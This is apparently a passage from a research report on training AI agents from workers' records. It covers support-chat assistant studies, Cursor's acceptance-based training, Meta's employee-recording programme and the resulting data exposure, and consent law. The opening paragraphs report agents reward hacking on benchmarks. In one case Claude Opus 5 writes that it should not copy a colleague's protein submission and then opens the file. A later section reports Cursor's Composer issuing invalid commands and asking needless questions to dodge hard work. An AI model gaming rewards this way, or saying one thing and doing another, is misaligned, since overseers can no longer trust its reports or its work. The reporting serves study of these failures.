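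The agents in CheatBench's office task and Thaman's benchmark worked mainly with files and typed commands, so their rates of reward hacking may not apply to computer-use agents. Computer-use agents might have less access to a grader's hidden files, but they could still find a colleague's finished work in a shared folder. Neither benchmark compared agents trained on expert recordings with agents trained in other ways.

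An agent's stated reasons can help expose cheating, but they don't reliably predict what it will do. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit justification. In one of CheatBench's biology tasks, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its own ability. After several of its designs were rejected, it found a colleague's submission and wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy it, then opened the file with its next command. A process reward model that scored only the written reasoning would have rewarded that step.

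## Field studies of systems trained on workers' records

Customer support by text chat leaves an unusually full record, because workers type nearly everything they tell a customer and their employer often knows whether they solved the problem. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied what happened when a company gave its support staff an AI assistant trained on such chats.

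### An assistant modelled on the best support workers

The company sells business software to small American firms. Most of its support workers are in the Philippines. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and workers spend most of that time finding out what is wrong.

An outside AI company built the assistant on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It trained the model further on past chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The company wanted the model to pick up habits that are hard to write down, such as when to ask a clarifying question or how to calm an angry customer. It then trained the model to favour replies that were empathetic and professional and offered suitable documentation.

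During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the firm's technical documents. Only the worker could see the suggestions, and she could send, edit or ignore them. The assistant suggested nothing on topics with too little training data.

The firm introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Each worker needed a three-hour training session, only two people could teach it, and the budget covered a limited number of users. Colleagues in the same team therefore started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences to estimate the assistant's effect:

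yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the output of worker i in month t, δ adjusts for busy and quiet months, α adjusts for how good the worker usually is, and X is her months of experience. AI is 1 once she has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the assistant's effect, and ε is what the other terms don't explain.

The data covered 3 million chats and 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom received the assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. Other statistical methods gave increases of 0.22 to 0.58. The firm had also run a small randomised pilot. The researchers didn't know who was in its control group, so they compared the 22 pilot users with all the other workers who lacked the assistant, and found an increase of 0.20.

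Most of the gain was in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction didn't change.

The effect varied widely between workers. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour and the quality of their work improved, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. Workers in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour, but those with more than a year's experience saw no gain. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant performed as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

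### Tacit knowledge or stock phrases

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant may have passed on the best workers' practices, including tacit ones. The assistant could also have helped novices by giving them ready-made sentences and product facts, as a good manual might have.

The results by topic fit the second explanation well. Chats about payroll and account access, which make up half of all chats, became about 10% shorter, while those on moderately rare topics became 14% shorter. The assistant also saved more time on topics that the individual worker had seldom handled. We would expect this pattern if the assistant mainly saved workers from searching for answers, since even novices already know how to handle common requests such as password resets.

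Some of the benefit may have come from the fluent English GPT-3 had already learned from other text, rather than from the firm's workers. The assistant made workers' English easier to understand and closer to that of a native American speaker, especially in the Philippines.

Stock phrases explain customers' behavior less convincingly. Customers became noticeably friendlier and asked for a manager almost a quarter less often. If cheerful wording had caused this, the tone of the workers' messages should have become more positive, but it barely changed. It was already close to the top of the scale, though, so the measure may have missed an improvement.

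Outages of the assistant provide some evidence of lasting learning. During them, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This improvement appeared among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. The benefit also grew with time, which is consistent with workers learning from the suggestions.

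But outages were rare, and the estimates are rough. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. A worker is unlikely to do better without the help than with it, so the chats during outages may have been easier. The researchers also had no data on whether workers solved the problems in those chats. A worker who had memorised the product facts and useful phrases would also be faster during an outage, so the result doesn't show what kind of knowledge she had gained.

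Losing AI help has hurt performance in other settings. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but after losing it they did worse and gave up more often. Because the trials used random assignment, they provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than the outages do. Support workers may differ because they have to read each suggestion, decide whether to send it and see how the customer responds.

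Changes in the workers' language are also hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar chats were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among workers with the assistant, the similarity between the most and least skilled workers' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and the less skilled changed their language more. This rise is substantial, given that one worker's chats from different months score only 0.67. Novices may have been learning to work like experts, or they may have been pasting in sentences that the assistant had learned from experts.

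The study shows that an assistant trained on workers' records can make novices much more productive, but not how much of the benefit came from the experts' judgment. It has no comparison that could settle this, such as an assistant trained on average workers' chats or one that only searched the documentation. The researchers say that top performers ask more questions before they offer a solution. Finding that novices with the assistant also began to ask more questions early in a chat, and kept doing so during its outages, would be better evidence of transferred skill than shorter chats are.

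### Why the best workers gained least

The assistant slightly lowered the quality of the most skilled workers' chats. They solved a smaller share of problems, and their customers were less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the assistant's suggestions distracted these workers, or that the workers began to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The most skilled workers followed suggestions about as often as everyone else, and did so more over time.

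Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern in a larger randomised trial at the Chinese company Alibaba. The trial covered 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job and about 2.56 million chats over four weeks in early 2024. An assistant trained on service chats, order details and customer information suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. The table groups workers by their customer ratings before the trial and shows how access to the assistant affected each group. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as dissatisfied.

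| Workers' earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Average rating | Dissatisfied customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | +0.81 | −21.5 points |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | +0.19 | −5.1 points |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | +0.08 | −2.1 points |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −4.0% | −0.28 | +7.0 points |

Customers of the highest-rated workers also became 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem within three days. There was no clear change for the other groups.

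The sizes of these rating effects call for some caution. The simple average of the five is about 0.16, counting the fourth as zero, but the effect across all workers was only 0.04. Both figures can be right only if the better workers made up much more of the data. When people are chosen for unusually high or low ratings, their ratings also tend to move back towards the average, which would produce a similar pattern. Ni and colleagues say random assignment lets them compare top workers with and without the assistant, which should remove this source of error.

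Top workers showed little sign of trusting the assistant too much. The highest-rated fifth used it in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated fifth. Instead, the assistant seems to have disrupted how top workers divided their attention. Alibaba's workers handle two or three customers at once, and top workers who used the assistant spent longer in other chats before returning to the first customer. This part of the evidence is weaker because the experiment didn't randomly assign how people switched between chats.

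If the assistant mostly gives people the best workers' own methods, those workers have little to learn from it. The firm still benefits from their records, which is one reason Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest rewarding people for contributing to training. But the firm was still training the assistant on top workers' chats, so if those workers came to rely on it and stopped thinking of better replies, later versions would have fewer new solutions to learn from.

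The Alibaba trial also weakens one argument for the tacit-knowledge explanation. Ni and colleagues don't mention giving top workers' chats extra weight when they describe the training, yet the weakest workers still gained most. So large gains for novices aren't enough to show that an assistant has captured what the best workers know.

### Learning from accepted and rejected code

Code editors produce another kind of work record on a very large scale. Cursor, an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains Tab's model on programmers' responses to these suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

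In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting code only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. This method needs responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. Each cycle takes up to two hours.

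The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly have changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main improvement was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

Whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is somewhat informative. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites earlier research in which acceptance correlated strongly with how productive programmers felt. But accepting a suggestion takes only a keypress, and programmers often change their minds afterwards. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), users of a tool for writing automation scripts accepted 40,938 suggestions, but later deleted 18% of them and heavily rewrote another 7%.

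Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested how carefully people check suggestions before accepting them. They gave 55 programming students an assistant that sometimes suggested a line that didn't fit, such as one that counted down when the student needed to count up. Students who more often pressed Tab to accept a suggestion also accepted more of these planted lines (correlation 0.73). Some of that correlation is expected, since anyone who accepts everything will accept the bad lines too. The students were also beginners, and professionals may check more carefully.

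The acceptance rate can rise even when the suggestions are no better. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that uses typing speed and similar signals to decide when to ask a model for a suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, although the filter did not use the code itself. Rejections can be just as hasty, and *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal.

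If the accountant's software learned this way, a suggestion to approve an invoice would earn the same reward whether she phoned the site before accepting it or accepted it just to clear her screen before going home. The reward would also come too early to reflect the result of an audit.

GitHub, whose Copilot assistant competes with Cursor, now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Counting the characters that stay is a better test, but faulty code can remain in a program for years, just as a wrongly approved invoice can remain in the accounts.

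Cursor also rewards its coding agent, Composer, partly according to the edits it makes, and tracks whether they remain in the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two reward hacks that appeared with real users. Training originally left out any attempt in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Asking a question is often right, as the accountant's phone call was, but the agent was doing it to avoid difficult work. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

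Independent evidence on Cursor concerns the editor as a whole. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as much code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Automatic warnings about possible faults rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The study shows that people can accept a lot of code that later makes a project harder to maintain. It can't show whether training on acceptance caused the problems, because the projects had adopted Cursor by March 2025, before the company described the new Tab model, and many were also using its agent.

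### When the records contain the AI's habits

Once people work with AI, recordings of their work also include the AI's choices. If an AI assistant suggests "approve" and an experienced accountant accepts without reading the invoice, the log will record the approval as the accountant's. A later model trained on that log would learn the assistant's choice as if the accountant had made it.

The damage depends on how many decisions people still make for themselves. Suppose accountants would reject 10% of a certain kind of invoice, and an assistant suggests approving all of them. If the accountants accept the suggestion unread in 40% of cases and judge the rest themselves, the logged rejection rate will be 6%. If a new model then suggests rejecting 6% of invoices, the next logged rate will be 8.4% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 6%), and the error will keep shrinking with each round. If the accountants judge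 only one case in ten themselves, the first logged rate will be 1% and the second only 1.9%. But if each new model always suggests the most common decision, it will suggest approval every time, and the logged rate will stay at 6% in the first case and 1% in the second.

In the support study, workers copied or closely retyped 38% of the assistant's suggestions, so the chats that might train later versions contained a good deal of its wording. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of decline during the study. Workers who received a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who had received an earlier one. But the study covered only a few versions over a matter of months.

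Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, measured how programmers' logs change over a longer period. They used records from code editors made by JetBrains, from October 2022 to October 2024. Half of the 800 programmers had started using the company's AI assistant by April 2024, and the other half never used it. The table shows the average month-to-month change in the count of each action.

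| Action | Users of the assistant | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Text pasted from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 |

A model trained on the users' recent logs would therefore learn to delete much more and switch windows more often than one trained on their 2022 logs. The programmers may not notice that their habits have changed. In a separate survey of 62 professionals who use AI, half said they edited their code as often as before, and 53% reported no change in how often they switched between tasks.

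The study doesn't show that AI caused these differences, because programmers who choose to use an assistant may differ from others in ways that also affect their logs. The non-users could also have used another company's AI tools, which would reduce the measured difference between the groups. The counts show that the logs changed, but not which actions began as an AI's suggestion.

A recorder could label those actions but would miss some. In Hutchison and colleagues' study, 34 of the 55 students typed out a suggestion character by character at least once instead of pressing Tab. An ordinary keystroke log would show this as the student's own work. Recordings made before AI assistants became common don't have this problem, but they show older software and rules.

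### Paid freelance work

AI agents now complete far more professional work than they did a year ago. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents do real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as the human professional did. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

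This is strong evidence that agents can produce work of professional quality, but it doesn't show how they learned to, because the index measures only the finished project. An agent could have learned from recordings of designers and engineers, from their published work, or from practice on automatically checked tasks. Each new model may also differ from the last in its size, its amount of practice and the software that runs it.

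Experiments on smaller agents show that crediting human recordings with the whole gain would be misleading. For instance, most of PC Agent-E's improvement came from actions that Claude had suggested. To measure how much recordings contribute to scores on the Remote Labor Index, a developer would need to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on recordings.

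## Case reports: employers and AI companies that collected work records

A large employer is well placed to test how much training on recordings improves an agent, because thousands of skilled people already use its computers every day. In 2026 several companies began collecting records of their employees' work or announced that they would. None is known to have published a comparison of models trained with and without those records.

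Most of what outsiders know about these projects comes from leaked memos, company spokespeople and employees who talked to journalists. These sources are good evidence of what a company did and how such a project can fail, but they can't show how common the practice is, because a company that records its staff without a leak or a protest rarely gets into the news.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

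On 21 April 2026, an AI researcher at Meta told colleagues about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), new recording software for US employees' computers. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the tool would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots. Its stated purpose was to improve Meta's models at ordinary computer tasks they had trouble with, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Employees could help by doing their normal work.

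Platformer reported that when an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that this wasn't possible on a work laptop. The tool could also record Gmail, and Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work. Meta left out its European staff, who work under stricter privacy and labour laws. A spokesman said that Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. He also said that safeguards protected sensitive content, but didn't say what the tool would exclude.

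Recordings like these are harder to train on than OpenCUA's. OpenCUA's annotators wrote down the goal of each task, but a tool that runs all day does not record goals. A model would have to infer what the accountant was trying to do, when she started and whether she succeeded. With only occasional snapshots, many clicks would also lack an image of the screen just before them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a more ambitious reason at a company meeting on 30 April. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes leaked audio in which he said AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things". He added that Meta's employees were, on average, much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data.

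Zuckerberg's reason for the recordings and the one in the memo would justify recording different people. Almost anyone who uses a computer can show how to use a dropdown menu. The intelligence of Meta's staff matters only if the recordings also teach a model which option to choose. Zuckerberg assumed they would, but Meta has released no evidence that they do.

Contractors can also be experts. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that doctors, lawyers and bankers now write tasks and grade answers for AI companies. Mercor, a platform that hires such people, was offering machine-learning experts $70 to $120 an hour in October. Cost may therefore be a better reason to record employees than their intelligence. If Meta recorded 10,000 employees for 30 hours a week, buying the same number of hours at Mercor's rates would cost $21 million to $36 million a week, whereas Meta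 already pays its employees' wages.

Bosworth also wanted agents to do most of the work while employees directed and corrected them, and to learn from the points where people stepped in. This resembles DAgger, with the corrections coming from ordinary work. If an agent picked the wrong supplier and the accountant took over, the recording would show how to recover from a mistake she would never have made herself. Meta was already urging staff to use agents, so some recordings may have contained such corrections, but they may equally have contained agents' choices that employees accepted without checking.

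### What the tool collected

On 29 May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that MCI was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites. Meta had told its staff that the tool would also capture emails and direct messages that colleagues abroad sent to people in the United States. The senders had no control over the software because it ran on the recipients' computers.

Meta spokesman Dave Arnold said the tool focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. But a model can't learn a decision from interaction alone. Without the content, the accountant's log shows only that she opened a menu and picked the third option. The log has to include the content to show that she rejected a charge for site preparation, and it then also shows the supplier's bank details.

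Some employees complained that MCI had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days. Keystrokes and clicks take up very little data, so the tool may have been sending many screen images, or the software may have had a fault. Arnold declined to say how much data it was collecting.

One employee used Claude to analyse MCI's log files, and others repeated the analysis. She found that Meta had attached the tool to its existing security software. This gave it access to code changes, the web addresses people visited, the text they copied and pasted, and the times their computers went to sleep and woke up. It stored this information unencrypted. She concluded in a post that Meta could build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Arnold called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to discuss its claims. The post later disappeared,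 and he wouldn't say whether Meta had removed it.

Copied text would be a valuable addition to a work trace because it shows which fact a person took from a document and where she used it. Calling the trace "complete" would still be an overstatement, since the tool would not record an accountant's phone call.

Meta also told staff that it would separate the recordings from information that identified employees. As a result, it couldn't look up or delete one person's data, so an employee who later objected couldn't withdraw what the tool had already collected. Removing her name from a file also doesn't make it anonymous if it contains her conversations.

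### Protest, layoffs and a partial retreat

By mid-May, employees at several US offices were finding leaflets in meeting rooms and toilets and on vending machines. The leaflets called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked staff to sign a petition, according to The Next Web (2026). The leaflets also cited the US law that protects workers who organise to improve their conditions.

The petition, reproduced in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, demanded that Meta stop collecting "computer-use" data to train AI. It also complained that privacy reviews had not been completed, including the kind Meta requires before processing employees' data. Bosworth had told staff in April that the project had completed a privacy review.

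On 20 May, Meta laid off 10% of its workforce, or about 8,000 people. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a plan Meta had considered to shrink many teams by 60% through layoffs and transfers, on the assumption that AI would let the smaller teams do as well as before. It quotes a Reuters report that, the night before the May layoffs, Meta called off planning for a second round due in November.

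The May layoffs came only a month after MCI was announced. That left very little time to train an agent on the recordings, test it and give it somebody's job, so the layoffs aren't evidence that such agents replaced anyone. But the layoffs gave employees good reason to worry about what later agents would do.

Meta also assigned employees to write training material. The State of AI, citing Business Insider, reports that Meta moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit that wrote coding puzzles and other problems Meta's models couldn't yet solve. Most learned of the move from an unexpected email, and the alternative was to leave the company. Six weeks later, Meta made the work voluntary. Problems like these can serve as tasks for training by reward, whereas a recording of ordinary work can do so only if someone can also check the result.

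Meta made its first concession on MCI on 2 June. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for a full exemption, The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports. Remote workers with internet problems were among those who could ask, DIGIT says. By then the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, according to the BBC.

The petition later passed 1,800 signatures, about 2% of the roughly 80,000 employees that the layoff figures imply. That percentage is a poor measure of how many objected, because Meta was recording only its US staff and people may hesitate to sign a petition against their employer during layoffs.

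### The exposed data

Meta discovered on 18 June that employees could open MCI data they had no reason to see. eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* reports that Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, said the company had dealt with the problem within four hours, but that the first fix didn't last. On 22 June, an engineer wrote in an internal notice that anyone in the company could open databases of MCI data. WIRED reported that the exposure covered 45,000 tables, which included private conversations, transcriptions, performance data and the full text of prompts.

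Business Insider (2026) reported that Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe). WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reported that Meta suspended MCI the same day and told journalists before it told its staff. The tool was still recording that afternoon because the suspension took time to reach every computer.

One employee pointed out that thousands of people had opened tax and medical information on their work computers, according to a Reuters story in Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed the recordings, but its investigation had only just begun.

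Bosworth admitted that the way Meta had implemented MCI fell short of the standards in its own privacy review. The petition had warned of this kind of disclosure weeks earlier. The promise not to use recordings in performance reviews also offered limited protection, because a tool that records a manager's screen can capture the reviews she writes, and other employees may then be able to read them.

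An employee who asks an AI agent to redo a piece of work often explains what was wrong with it. Her prompts are therefore closer to a think-aloud record than her clicks are, and may contain some of the reasons missing from a keystroke log. They also reveal more about her than most of what is on her computer.

MCI was still suspended in September, and Meta said participation would be optional if MCI returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Token Runner had found no later change by 28 October, when it published a timeline.

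No model is publicly known to have been trained on the recordings. Meta has not explained how it used them, and Token Runner found conflicting accounts of whether they were used to train a model. Even if Meta confirmed that they were, an improvement in its agents could have come from the 6,500 people writing problems or from something else.

### Files from previous jobs

In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a company that supplies training data, were asking contractors to upload real work from their past or current jobs. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) says the aim was to test how well AI performs real professional tasks. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, a summary of the same WIRED report, says the files would help with training as well as evaluation.

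These files are finished work, such as presentations and code, not logs of keystrokes. OpenAI also wanted the request that led to each one. The accountant might send the manager's email asking her to deal with the invoice, and her note to the supplier, but no record of what she did in between. That can be enough for a test, since an agent can receive the same request and a grader can compare its result with hers. The test would be unfair, though, if the right answer depended on phoning the site manager and the agent couldn't do that.

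The contractors had to remove confidential material themselves, and OpenAI offered a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help. They could presumably withhold a file they thought too sensitive, but their former employers and the customers whose details appeared in the files could not. A contractor may also not know what a former employer considers confidential, particularly years after leaving.

Carefully removing identifying details can make a file less useful. Suppose the accountant blacks out the supplier's name in every document. Readers then can't tell that the firm had used this supplier for years without seeing such a charge, which is what made the invoice suspicious. Replacing the name with "Supplier A" throughout would keep that information, but someone might still identify the supplier from the drainage work, the amount and the date.

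### Code, company documents and tax returns

Microsoft's leaders think they can build better coding models using the code that roughly 100,000 software engineers at the company have written and are still writing, according to Holmes and Mann in *How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees*. The engineers can hardly refuse to contribute, because writing code for Microsoft is their job.

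Code is a good record in one respect, because a program can run and test it. How much of an engineer's judgment it contains depends partly on whether Microsoft includes earlier drafts and reviewers' comments. In the Pencil Code experiment, earlier drafts helped a model fix mistakes. Reviewers' comments might add the reasons for changes.

The newest code may be the least informative about how engineers work. Google said in April that AI was generating 75% of its new code, Platformer reported. If Microsoft's share is similar, a model trained on its recent code will learn largely from code that other models generated. Microsoft's leaders expect an advantage over rivals, but it has not been measured so far.

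Particle News' *xAI Sought Employee Tax Returns to Train Grok* collects reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked employees for real tax returns and supporting documents so that its Grok model could give better help before the April US tax deadline. It extended the request to friends and relatives who had used an accountant. In exchange, it offered a payment and early access to a financial product, but some people said they were still waiting to be paid and that the manager in charge had left.

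xAI's interest in people who had used an accountant suggests that it wanted professional work and not just more forms. A finished return shows which expenses the accountant claimed, but not the ones she considered and left out or the questions she asked her client. The client could decide whether to send the return, but the request doesn't seem to have involved the accountant.

Tax returns also contain bank details and Social Security numbers, which are useful to identity thieves. At least one outlet noted that there was no public proof that xAI had put the returns into a model. This case is the least certain because Particle News summarises other outlets' stories.

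Musk later described a much broader plan. In a meeting that he made public in August, he told staff that SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February, would train Grok on "the sum total of all SpaceX information". Tech Brew reports that this included data from employees. Musk told staff that they would be "the parents of the AI" and that it would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs.

Company records may leave out part of an expert's reasoning. An engineering report, for example, contains the conclusion its author was willing to sign, but may omit the doubts she raised in conversation. Musk's announcement is evidence of what SpaceX intended, but not of which files it used or whether Grok improved.

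Amazon may be doing something similar to Meta. According to a summary of Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026), Amazon captures employees' mouse movements and workflows to automate tasks. Caixin labels the summary as AI-generated, so the claim needs confirmation from a firmer source.

### Workers who withhold what they know

In China, the argument has been mostly about written instructions. A project called colleague.skill went viral there in the spring of 2026. It supposedly turns a co-worker's way of working into a skill file that an AI agent can use. Its developer, Zhou Tianyi of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said it began as satire, according to Digital Today, which cites MIT Technology Review. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that versions also appeared for Steve Jobs and the Buddha.

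People reacted strongly to the joke because some employers were already doing what it mocked. They were pressing employees to write down their procedures and how they made decisions so that AI agents could take over the work. According to *When workers become ‘skills’*, other firms reportedly used the chat histories and documents of former employees to train "digital workers" that continued their tasks. These employees had little chance to refuse because they had already left.

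There is much less evidence that such copies make good decisions. Global Neighbours' *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* describes a skill file that appeared shortly after the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known adviser on college admissions. It was based on his books and interviews and was supposed to advise students in his style. A model can sound like Zhang but recommend a different college than he would have, and a student might not find out for years.

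Yang Fangxian of 53AI says the logic of executives' decisions may be even easier to extract than that of other workers' decisions. Executives leave a lot of memos and minutes, which may help. But the results of many of their decisions take years to appear and have several causes, so it is hard to tell which decisions are worth copying.

Within a week of colleague.skill's success, a developer named Deng Xiaoxian released a tool for resisting it, anti-distillation.skill. "Distilling" a worker means extracting her knowledge for an AI system to use. An employee gives the tool the skill file her manager has asked for, and it returns a version that looks complete and professional but lacks the knowledge that made the original valuable. Deng, who has a legal background, told China Daily (*AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*) that employers were turning workers into replaceable components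 and would not pay them for it.

The accountant's file might contain the instruction "when a familiar supplier bills for something new, ring the site before approving". A version in the style of Deng's tool could read "review unusual charges carefully and consult the relevant colleagues". An agent would learn almost nothing from the second version, because it doesn't specify which charges are unusual or whom to ask. But the advice isn't wrong, and a manager who has never processed invoices might well accept it.

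In Collins's terms, the missing insight is relational tacit knowledge. The accountant could easily state her rule until doing so threatened her job. Employers who collect expertise to replace people may therefore make people less willing to write down what they know.

No one has published measurements of how many altered files reached an employer's agents, or how much worse those agents became. The tool's popularity online doesn't show how many people used it at work, and some may have shared it as another joke. The tool does show that an altered file is easy to produce.

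Workers can leave useful content out of a document more easily than out of a recording. To falsify a log of her decisions, the accountant would have to make bad decisions, and she could lose the job she is trying to protect. The support workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied were in a similar position, because they had to type a useful answer or leave the customer without help. But a log contains fewer of the reasons behind decisions than a document does, and a person can keep the revealing part of her work out of it by making a phone call or pausing the recording.

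Withholding a few records can make a log much less useful for training if those records cover difficult cases. Suppose 10 of every 100 invoices require judgment, and the accountant handles five of those ten while the recording is paused. The log still covers 95% of her invoices, but only half of the ones that could teach a model her judgment. Losing five invoices at random would remove an average of only 0.5 difficult ones. The reports about Meta describe people pausing the tool for private matters, such as making a personal appointment, and not to hide their skill, but an employer would see the same gap in the log either way.

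People who made records before they knew about AI training had no reason to hide anything from a future agent, which helps explain why firms want old chats and the files of former employees. These people also had no chance to object, so the records least likely to contain deliberate gaps are often ones that people never agreed to share for this purpose.

An employer could test a suspicious skill file by giving an agent old invoices whose correct treatment is known, once with the file and once without it. The invoices would have to be difficult, because a capable agent can handle routine ones without help. If the file made no difference, the accountant might have removed the useful parts, or she might have written down everything she could. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, the expert tutors' account of their own methods also fell short, and nobody suspected them of hiding anything.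 A manager who punished people for unhelpful files would therefore punish some who had been honest.

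## Consent, ownership and bargaining power: laws, surveys and arguments

An accountant who secretly removes the useful parts of her skill file is refusing to share what she knows. She might prefer to refuse openly, but her manager influences her pay, her promotion and perhaps whether she keeps her job. If he asks whether the firm may record her screen to train an agent, she may agree only because she fears what would happen if she refused. Her signed form would look the same as one from a colleague who was happy to help.

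Drivers who work for Amazon's delivery contractors must sign consent forms for cameras made by Netradyne to get the job, according to the Social Science Research Council. Netradyne's chief executive has said that its safety system captured and analysed a billion minutes of driving video and mapped US roads in three dimensions. The forms don't describe the drivers as AI trainers, so a driver could agree to a safety camera without learning what else her driving would help to build.

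Consent means more when workers can refuse without consequences. A firm could leave recording off until a worker turns it on, and keep managers from learning who leaves it off. Keeping this private is hard in a team of five, where everybody knows who volunteered. Paying volunteers rewards them for agreeing, but it also puts more pressure on workers who need the money.

An accountant who freely agrees to be recorded can't consent for the people whose information is on her screen. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) describes a pharmacist whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments. She reviewed patients' blood work and symptoms, often with an interpreter. A recording meant to capture her judgment would have to include those details, because she based her judgment on them, and any interpreter would be recorded too. Patients who came for treatment might not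 feel able to refuse. In medicine and law, the professional's duty of confidentiality protects the patient or client, so an employee's signature can't waive it.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including the accountant's clicks and the names on her screen. An employer needs a legal ground to use such data. Consent is one, but only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give.

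The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in 2020 guidelines that employees can rarely give their employer free consent, because they depend on the employer and may fear the consequences of refusing. The Board allows exceptions where refusing does no harm at all. In its example, a film crew films in an office, and staff who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building.

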